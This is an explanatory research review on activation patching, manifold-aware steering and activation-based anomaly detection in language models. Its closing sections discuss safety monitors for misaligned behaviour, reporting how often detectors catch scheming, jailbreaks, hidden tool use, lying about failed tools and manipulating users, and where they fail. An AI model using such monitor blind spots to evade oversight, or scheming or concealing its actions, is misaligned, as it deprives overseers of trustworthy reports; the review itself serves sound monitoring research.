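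- Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average.

Ablation should measure only the effect of losing information about the input, which Li and Janson call deletion. But the replacement activation can also add false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any training input.

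For the six-coordinate curve from the first section, zero and mean ablation both move every state to the centre, which is far from every point on the curve. Resampling keeps the state on the curve, but its new position may be inconsistent with the rest of the model's activations.

Li and Janson measured the damage in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling. None of these replacement values depends on the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation harsher than mean ablation, with more components having to stay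 intact to preserve performance. The optimal constant may not be a state the model naturally reaches either, because it is chosen only to produce good predictions.

### Swapping one coordinate on a ring

Patching uses only values from real inputs, but combining them can still produce an unnatural state. If the natural states form a ring of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Taking the first from (0, 1) and the second from (1, 0) gives the centre. A swap stays on the ring only if the two points' first coordinates have the same absolute value, so almost every swap leaves it. If the natural states fill the whole disc, only about 9% of swaps between random points leave it.

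Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that a set contains the outcome of every coordinate swap between its points only if it contains every combination of the values that each coordinate takes. This is because patching can produce any such combination, starting from a point with the right first coordinate and replacing the others one at a time. A convex set that meets this condition must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Some non-convex sets also meet it, such as the four corners of a square aligned with the axes.

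The theorem guarantees that for any other set, at least one swap produces a point outside it, but not that most swaps do or that those points are far from the set. The result also depends on which coordinates the researcher swaps. If weekdays and months lie on circles in perpendicular planes and vary independently, swapping one coordinate of the weekday circle usually creates an unnatural state, but swapping both of its coordinates together never does.

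### Measurements in language models

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered states for three methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions.
- Sparse autoencoders replace each state with their reconstruction of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new coordinates for the activation space, so that swapping some of them between inputs changes the output as if a single variable had changed.

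Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into another. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural states was larger than the distance between two natural samples. But any reconstruction error would increase this distance for sparse autoencoders. Grant and colleagues also stress that such differences don't make a method's conclusions wrong.

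*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions in Gemma 3 stayed within the natural range, citing cosines above 0.99 between the altered states and the originals. This check is weak. The natural range the paper gives for pairs of states starts at 0.997, which suggests that all states share a large common vector, so a small shift in an unnatural direction would hardly change the cosine.

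### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence from the natural states harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For example, a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W gives the same result for h and h + v whenever Wv = 0. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Whether a divergence does harm also depends on the researcher's claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output can still affect an intermediate step that the researcher wants to explain.

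They illustrate the pernicious case with a small network in which three ReLU units take four numbers as input, and a positive total output means class A. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for all four states. Adding the class A average minus the class B average to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs class A, as the experimenter would expect, but the total comes entirely from the third unit.

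Such a state can also behave normally in one context and not in another. In an extended version of the network, with a third class C and a context signal, this patched state gives A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Natural states give C only when the signal is above 1.25, so an experiment that used only weak signals would not reveal the difference.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score falls to zero, and they conclude that the original effect came from the divergence. But this point is the average of the two natural class-A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A. A mixture of natural states can be unnatural, just as the average of points on a ring can lie off the ring.

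Their proposed training loss has a similar weakness. It pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values of the variables, and if those states form a ring, it pulls towards the empty centre. Even so, adding a small amount of this loss to DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, using the loss alone cut the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and in a related test the learned directions worked better on unfamiliar classes. Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways can still be active when divergence is lower.

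### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already argued that patching a subspace can succeed through a dormant pathway. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into the state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. The component h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but changing it would change the output.

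Suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1. Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1) and the same output. The second patch changes h₂ from 0 to 2 because the two inputs differ in h₁, which has no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used prompts that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first, and trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

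| Location | Learned direction | Without the part that later steps ignore | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the feedforward layer, patching the learned direction works much better than patching the entire layer, but most of its effect disappears when the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores is removed. Makelov and colleagues found such directions even after they replaced the layer's weights with random ones. They expect similar directions to exist in most feedforward layers that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

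In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results in GPT-2 but reject the word "illusion". They argue that patching along the feedforward direction failed to find any structure, because it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts.

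Their main objection is that the test of removing the ignored part can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, they calculate that h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect. But h₃ keeps its full effect if the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, although a footnote in the reply predicts that rescaling makes the loss even larger. The dormant direction (1, 1, 0) also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that an ignored part does not prove an illusion.

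Patching the whole feedforward layer did not weaken the model's preference at all, which also supports the GPT-2 result. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might contain two real signals that cancel when patched together, but they consider this unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result. These findings are good evidence that a learned direction's success doesn't show what the layer normally does, but they don't establish how often researchers are misled in practice.

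Measuring distance from the natural states could not settle such cases. In the toy network, the state (1, 0, 5) from the genuine patch is 2.83 units from the nearest natural state, while the state (3, 2, 1) from the dormant patch is closer, at 2.45.

### A benchmark with known answers

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested detectors on cases with a known mechanism. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B. Each pathway has a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt reaches, so it is inactive on all of them. A successful intervention worked through the wrong mechanism if the answer flips back when the pathways are turned off.

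In three versions of the benchmark, a pathway pushes individual neurons outside their natural range. In the hardest version, the pathway acts through 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its range, so only their combination is unnatural. The table gives the range of average scores across models, tasks and versions. A score is the chance that a detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

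| Detector | Some neurons out of range | All neurons in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from the local PCA plane | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of adding the off-plane part to other states | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection of later layers, then range limits | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

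The two distances often do worse than guessing, because wrong-mechanism successes tend to be closer to the natural states than genuine successes are. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. The last two detectors restrict later neurons to the range of values they take on natural prompts with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference disappears. These detectors work well on pathways that push neurons outside that range, but Liu and Chen caution that they designed those pathways to be visible to this kind of test. No detector is reliable on the hardest version.

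*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI answers, uses a simpler rule. It flags activations whose Mahalanobis distance from the average (which accounts for how much activations vary in each direction) is above 2. It then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score. In a Gaussian cloud with 100 dimensions, a typical natural state is at a distance of 10, so this threshold would flag nearly everything. A large effect also isn't evidence of a wrong mechanism, since genuine patches have large effects too.

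Training an intervention to succeed makes it more likely to work through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with pathways that push neurons out of range. On a pronoun task, 81 to 100% of the successful interventions worked mostly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

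In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5 7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using its usual direction and the main PCA direction. In that case, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such neurons. These low rates don't rule out pathways that keep every neuron in range, because the same test detected at most 2.6% of planted pathways of this kind.

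### What can an experimenter infer from a successful patch?

A successful patch shows that the rest of the model can turn the altered state into the new answer. This is enough to show that the patch can control the model, but showing how the model normally produces the answer requires further evidence, especially if the direction was found by training.

Researchers can also patch the whole component, since a direction that works much better than the component containing it is suspicious. Makelov and colleagues also recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because all earlier results for a token pass through it. Testing a patch in varied contexts can reveal changes that appear only in some contexts, and keeping later neurons within their natural range can expose some hidden pathways.

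By these standards, Gurnee and colleagues' swap between the average states for two character counts is better evidence than deleting the curve's main directions. The swap moves the state to about where another count would put it, while deletion gives every count the same position, which may be far from where any count would normally be.

Even a patch that uses the normal mechanism may not have the same effect after another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't detect such interactions. Their test needs four outputs: with neither component changed, with each changed while the other stays fixed, and with both changed. If the effects simply add up, then

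Y(both) − Y(first only) − Y(second only) + Y(neither) = 0

They applied this to two groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small. One group copies the missing name to the output, and the other steers the copying heads away from the repeated name. The effects were close to additive. In the median run, the interaction was 2.62% of the copying head's typical effect, although the largest interaction within a run was typically 17.4%. Because the test fixes the copying head's output, it does not measure how the steering heads change what that head copies.

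## Does steering work better when it follows the manifold?

Steering changes a model's hidden states to push its output towards a chosen behaviour, whereas patching copies part of a state from another input. In linear steering, the most common form, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. The vector is usually the average state for examples of the behaviour minus the average for examples without it. If the states a model normally produces lie on a curve, adding a fixed vector can move them off it.

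Suppose that the states for the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. Its midpoint is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.22 from Saturday, so it hardly favours any day. The Monday-to-Thursday vector also works badly when added to other starting points. Adding any nonzero vector shorter than the diameter leaves only two points of the circle on it. Adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector to Thursday, for example, gives a state 2.93 from the centre.

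Steering along the arc changes the angle instead. The state stays at a distance of 1 from the centre and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They took the last token's state at layer 28 of 32, reduced it to 64 PCA coordinates and averaged the states for each correct answer. They then fitted a spline through these averages to get their activation manifold.

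Their behaviour manifold is a second curve, fitted to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the model's output probabilities over the prompts with that answer, using one entry for each possible answer and a single entry for all other tokens combined. Because these probabilities add up to 1, their square roots give a point on a sphere of radius 1. The curve is a spline that runs along this sphere. For weekdays it forms a loop, because the model gives most of the probability not assigned to the correct day to the neighbouring days.

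Path lengths along the two curves correlate at 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other three concepts. Straight-line distances between the average states match the behaviour manifold less well, with a correlation of only 0.36 for ages. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry. For letters and ages, the high correlation is weak evidence for this, because both curves pass through the averages in the known order. Even if the averages were random points in 64 dimensions, both path lengths would grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so they would still correlate strongly.

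The steering experiment is more informative. For each pair of answers, the researchers placed 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line, then inserted them into the model's run on 16 prompts. Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the study, adds that the straight path made the model predict tokens that are not days of the week.

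Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural an output p is by finding the nearest point q on the behaviour manifold and computing −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if p and q are identical. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the sum of this value over the 50 points.

| Concept | Distance from natural outputs, curve | Distance from natural outputs, straight line | Reverse test, R² of optimised path | Reverse test, R² of straight line |
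|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight path's total is 2.6 to 3 times the curve's, but for weekdays both totals are small. A total of 0.93 over 50 points corresponds to a typical overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) of about 0.98, where 1 means the distributions are identical. For ages, the overlap is about 0.76 on the straight path and 0.90 on the curve.

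The experiment's design favours the curve in two ways. First, the spline passes exactly through the average states for the answers in between, which already tend to produce those answers. A chain of straight segments through the same averages would share this advantage and would be a useful control. Second, the curved method replaced only the 64 PCA coordinates and kept the rest of each prompt's state, while the linear method replaced the whole state with an average. Some of the damage from linear steering may therefore come from losing information about the prompt. Both paths run between the same two averages, so the choice between them matters mainly for intermediate values.

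In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 outputs along the behaviour manifold, then adjusted states that started on the straight line until the model produced those outputs. The resulting path bent towards the activation manifold, as the R² values in the table show. For three of the concepts, they also penalized changes in the states' length. That penalty alone bends a path outwards, but the weekday path bent without it. This is better evidence of a link between the two manifolds than the path lengths are, because the target outputs do not specify where the states should be. However, only four layers remain after layer 28, and the search covered just 32 PCA coordinates, which limited how much states could differ and still produce the same output.

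The approach also extends to surfaces. When the model learned a five-by-five grid of words from a random walk, moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the column of the predicted word but not its row. In a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, steering along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguously placed cars, while steering along the curve produced a car that moved smoothly. These images are direct evidence that steering works better along the curve. The network's activations and behaviour also had a correlation of 0.99, but Wurgaft and colleagues computed the "behaviour" from the activations' distances to points on the activation manifold, so the correlation is not direct evidence.

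### Beliefs about a normal distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model's internal states for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, lay along one curve. The states for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, lay along another.

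Moving states halfway along the straight line towards the average state for 700 raised the predicted mean from 300 to 500, but it also made the predictions much more spread out than intended. Following a spline through the average states kept the spread close to its target. A third method, which combined linear probes for different means, preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

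Curvature may explain only part of the extra spread. The logarithm of a normal distribution is quadratic, so averaging two such functions with the same spread gives a third with that spread and a mean halfway between. If the log-probabilities were exact and depended linearly on the last layer's state, steering along a straight line would have worked perfectly. The extra spread must come from departures from this ideal, such as too much probability on unlikely numbers.

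The model also makes broad predictions without steering. When the mean of the input switched abruptly from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Comparing the steered states with these transitional ones would show whether the straight line leaves the set of states the model naturally produces or only crosses a different part of it.

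### Curved steering for traits without an order

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for steering traits such as humour and power-seeking, whose values have no obvious order. It uses a version of kernel PCA that applies PCA to products of up to two or three of the state's entries. The method keeps 20 of the resulting coordinates, adds a fixed vector to them and maps the result back to activation space, where the straight step generally becomes a curved one. It then restores the part of the original state that the 20 coordinates miss.

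To show that activations are curved, the researchers trained autoencoders on states for four behaviours and took 500 random pairs of states for each. They divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance and found many ratios well above 1. But they measured the surface distance in activation space and the straight-line distance between the autoencoder's compressed coordinates, so even a flat surface would have a ratio of 2 if the decoder doubled every distance. Differences in this scaling could also explain why the ratios varied between behaviours.

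In seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, Curveball changed the answers of Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini more than linear steering did. For power-seeking in Llama, for example, the probability of the matching answer rose by 47 percentage points with Curveball and 16 with linear steering. But when an AI judge scored free text, Curveball scored higher than linear steering in three comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. It raised Llama's rudeness score by 26 points, compared with 86 for linear steering. The judge's scores measure how strongly the trait appears, but they don't measure whether the text remains fluent.

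In tests on artificial spheres, Curveball's advantage grew with curvature. However, Raval and colleagues increased the curvature by shrinking the spheres while keeping the same range of steering strengths, so linear steps increasingly overshot. Curveball could hardly overshoot, because in these tests its map back to the original space returned a weighted average of sampled points.

### Rotation at a fixed length

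Spherical steering rotates a state towards the steering direction without changing its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describe a state x by its length r and its cosine with the unit steering direction s. If v is the unit vector along the part of x perpendicular to s, spherical steering sets the cosine to a chosen value γ:

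y = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

Linear steering, x + αs, changes both the state's length and its cosine with s. If the state and s both have length 1 and start out perpendicular, reaching a cosine of 0.7 takes an α of 0.98. This raises the state's length to 1.40 but leaves its component perpendicular to s unchanged. Spherical steering to the same cosine keeps the length at 1 but shrinks that component to 0.71.

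In seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well on states scaled to length 1 as on the originals. Probes that used only the length had close to chance accuracy. But length did affect fluency. At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated state 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of the four lengths tried. Modest increases in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves less room for other information. In the example above, the extra 20% increases the length of the rest of the state from 0.71 to 0.86 times the original state's length.

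Fixing a state's length constrains it much less than keeping it on a low-dimensional manifold. In 4,096 dimensions, the states of a given length form a 4,095-dimensional sphere, most of which may be far from any natural state. Rotation follows the weekday circle only if it is in the circle's plane and around its centre.

### Pulling edited states back

Another option is to learn the full distribution of activations and use it to correct states after steering. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, on a billion residual-stream states from the middle layers of two Llama models. To correct a steered state, they mix it with noise in equal parts and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. This tends to replace unnatural details with natural ones while keeping the broad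 content.

The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two samples, here generated and real states. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance between them was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real states and 6.91 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The learned distribution is therefore close to the real one but not identical.

The researchers then steered this Llama with 500 randomly chosen SAE features and had an AI judge score the outputs for concept and fluency. The correction gave better combinations of concept and fluency scores, both for these features and for three personas. Comparing at equal fluency matters because the correction may also undo some of the steering. For one persona, a corrected vector at strength 3 gave the same fluency as an uncorrected one at strength 2. The diffusion model receives one token's state at a time, without the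 prompt, so it can return a state that is natural in general but wrong for the context.

We would expect these gains if steering does damage by moving states away from natural ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a theory on that explanation in *Why Steering Works*. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they found that coherence was highest with almost no steering and fell as steering became stronger in either direction. They assume coherence falls because states move farther from a manifold, but the curves they fit depend on steering strength rather than a measured distance.

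### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces a given steered state. A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so its natural states are a finite set of points. In simplified form, a steered state from prompt s matches the natural state of prompt s′ only if

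g(Θ, v) = ‖F(s′) − F(s) − v‖² = 0

Here F gives a prompt's state, Θ is the model's weights and v is the steering vector. The function g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Since g is not zero everywhere, the probability that a given pair of prompts matches is zero, and so is the probability that any of finitely many pairs matches.

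This argument covers random vectors, and Mishra and colleagues extend it to differences between average states, provided each average uses at least two prompts. They also show that a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

The proof assumes a smooth activation function, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic. Real models don't use exact arithmetic. At 16 bits per entry, a state with 2,048 entries has at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 2³³⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 2,000 tokens, so many prompts must share a state. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a prompt that matches a steered state in a real model, though this count doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this gap and report that their experimental findings also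 held in a model rounded to 4 bits.

More importantly, a state that no prompt produces exactly can still be very close to one that a prompt does produce. The theorem also applies to a steering vector of length 10⁻¹², which would have no noticeable effect. By the same counting argument, almost no point on Wurgaft and colleagues' spline exactly matches a state that a prompt produces. Steering is likely to do damage only if it moves a state far from all the states that prompts produce, in a direction that later layers respond to. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

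In three models with up to about a billion parameters, they searched token by token for the prompt whose states were nearest to the steered ones. When given unsteered states, the search recovered the exact prompt. Steered states were clearly separated from those of every candidate token, though the nearest candidate was usually still the original token. The search kept each token's position fixed, so a different or longer context might produce closer states. Adding up to 64 worked examples to the prompt eventually changed the model's behaviour in a similar way to steering, but moved its states farther from the steered ones. Long contexts also change states for unrelated reasons, so this result is only weak evidence that no prompt comes close.

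### Does the method need a known order?

Most of the clear successes involve concepts whose order the researchers already knew. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the letters, ages and grid positions. They recovered the order from the activations only for weekdays and months, using the angle in the first two PCA directions. They name refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as untested cases. Modell's Manifold Probe, which steered release dates, also relied on known years.

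The curve is also less necessary when the values are known. A researcher who wants the model to answer "Wednesday" can average the states for Wednesday and insert the result directly. A curve is more useful for values with few or no examples, such as a mean of 437 in Sarfati and colleagues' task.

Curveball and the diffusion model do not need to be given an order, but neither shows that traits such as humour lie on curves. The diffusion results are stronger evidence that steering should stay near natural states, whatever shape those states form. Researchers could connect the two lines of work by applying the diffusion model to the straight paths between weekdays. If the corrected states passed through the days in order, they could get the main benefit of the curve without knowing the order in advance.

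## Does distance from the normal activations reveal unusual inputs?

Diffusion models can correct steered states because they have learned which activations are normal. Researchers can also use information about normal activations to detect unusual inputs. They record a model's hidden states on inputs they trust, score each new state by its distance from the recorded ones, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. This method, called out-of-distribution detection, needs no examples of harmful inputs, so in principle it can catch new kinds of attack.

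### Five ways to score a state

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If the trusted states have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new state h is

M(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))

Mahalanobis distance divides the step from the mean along each PCA direction by the standard deviation in that direction. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud has a standard deviation of 10 along the first direction and 0.5 along the second. A step of 10 along the first direction gives a distance of 1, while a step of 2 along the second gives a distance of 4. If the cloud is Gaussian, 61% of normal states lie beyond a distance of 1 and 0.03% lie beyond 4.

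Four other scores make different assumptions about the shape of the cloud:

- The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to its kth nearest stored state. It allows any shape but assumes that normal states are about equally dense everywhere.
- The subspace residual is ‖(I − VVᵀ)(h − μ)‖, where the columns of V are the main PCA directions. It assumes a nearly flat cloud and ignores all movement within the subspace. If V contains only the first axis of the example, a step of 1,000 along that axis scores 0.
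- The local outlier factor is the average density around the k nearest neighbours of h, divided by the density around h. Density here is one divided by the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, where the distance to a neighbour never counts as less than that neighbour's distance to its own kth neighbour.
- The density score is −log p(h), where p is a distribution fitted to normal states. For a single Gaussian it equals ½M² plus a constant. A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians. A normalising flow learns an invertible function f that turns the cloud into a simple distribution p₀, so that log p(h) = log p₀(f(h)) + log|det J(h)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f.

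The local outlier factor allows for clusters of different density. Suppose stored states are about 0.1 apart in one cluster and 1 apart in another. A new state at a distance of 1 from its neighbours has the same nearest-neighbour score near either cluster, but its local outlier factor is about 10 beside the tight cluster and about 1 in the loose one.

### Rings and clusters

A single Gaussian fails when the normal states form a ring. If they lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, their mean is the empty centre and their variance is ½ in each direction. Every normal state then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41, while the centre has a distance of 0. The midpoint between two equal clusters also has a distance of 0. The nearest-neighbour score correctly separates the centre from the ring. With 100 stored states spaced evenly around the ring, no point on it is more than 0.032 from a stored state,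 while the centre is 1 away from all of them.

That advantage fades as the dimension rises. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes twice as many states on a curve, but about a million times as many on a 20-dimensional set. Fitting a Gaussian requires estimating only a mean and a covariance matrix, so it can be the better choice even when the states don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

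In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues accounted for clusters in image classifiers by giving each class its own mean, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean. Language models have no fixed list of classes, so later detectors either fit one Gaussian to all the activations or find clusters automatically.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared these options in six language models. They fitted each detector to states from about 165,000 safe examples, then tested it on about 41,000 other safe examples and on harmful inputs. The harmful inputs were requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. Their own methods cluster the safe states using sparse autoencoder features, then score a new state against the nearest cluster. The table averages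 the results over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful inputs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Clusters, most frequent features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Clusters, learned features | 0.909 | 62% |
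| Linear probe trained on labelled examples | 0.986 | 94% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a successful detector must exploit the local structure of the activations. The safe states do have local structure. In three of the models, about 20 directions held 90% of the variance of a typical cluster's most active features, while all features and all safe states together required 43 to 78. But a single Gaussian, which does not use clusters, came within 0.02 of the best AUROC, and choosing separate features for each cluster by frequency lowered the AUROC to 0.790. Clusters helped more at a strict threshold, where two of the three cluster-based methods caught clearly more unusual inputs than the single Gaussian.

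Chen and colleagues chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled harmful examples, so even the label-free results benefited from some labels. A detector with a high AUROC can also still raise mostly false alarms when harmful inputs are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were harmful, the Mahalanobis detector would catch 48 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The probe would catch 94, but 98% of its flags would still be false at this threshold.

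### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the field's aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons". Such outputs may look fine. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that each mention a character. The models learned to answer correctly when the character had one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when the character had one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

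The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. A detector therefore had to detect Bob-like reasoning without any examples of it, and without flagging questions just because they were harder or used new names. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors.

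| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures came from the models or the data rather than the detectors. Llama never learned the faulty rules for hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was nothing to detect. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", which made even normal test questions look unusual. But both models learned the faulty rule for sentiment, and Llama also learned the one for populations, and the detectors still did little better than chance. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the study, called the Llama results "discouraging"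 for this reason.

The choice of score mattered less than the task. The local outlier factor averaged 0.85 in Mistral and 0.76 in Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance. The two scores correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. In Llama, the density under a normalising flow averaged only 0.58. The flow had learned from the original model's activations, so its density does not depend on the trusted questions. Using the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted questions in the flow's output instead raised the average to 0.74.

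Even where the detectors succeeded, they may have been recognising the names instead of the reasoning. They averaged 0.88 on modular addition, although Mistral barely learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on that task. The Mahalanobis detector also did better on most tasks in an earlier version with one fixed name of each kind, which fits this explanation.

### Failures that the training data left out

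*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of misalignment called MOOD. Most safety classifiers have seen examples of every well-known failure, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure that the set left out. They fitted a Gaussian to the classifier's last-layer activations on safe conversations, then added a multiple of each conversation's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian to the classifier's score. The table gives the share of failures caught with a classifier based on Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

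| Failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

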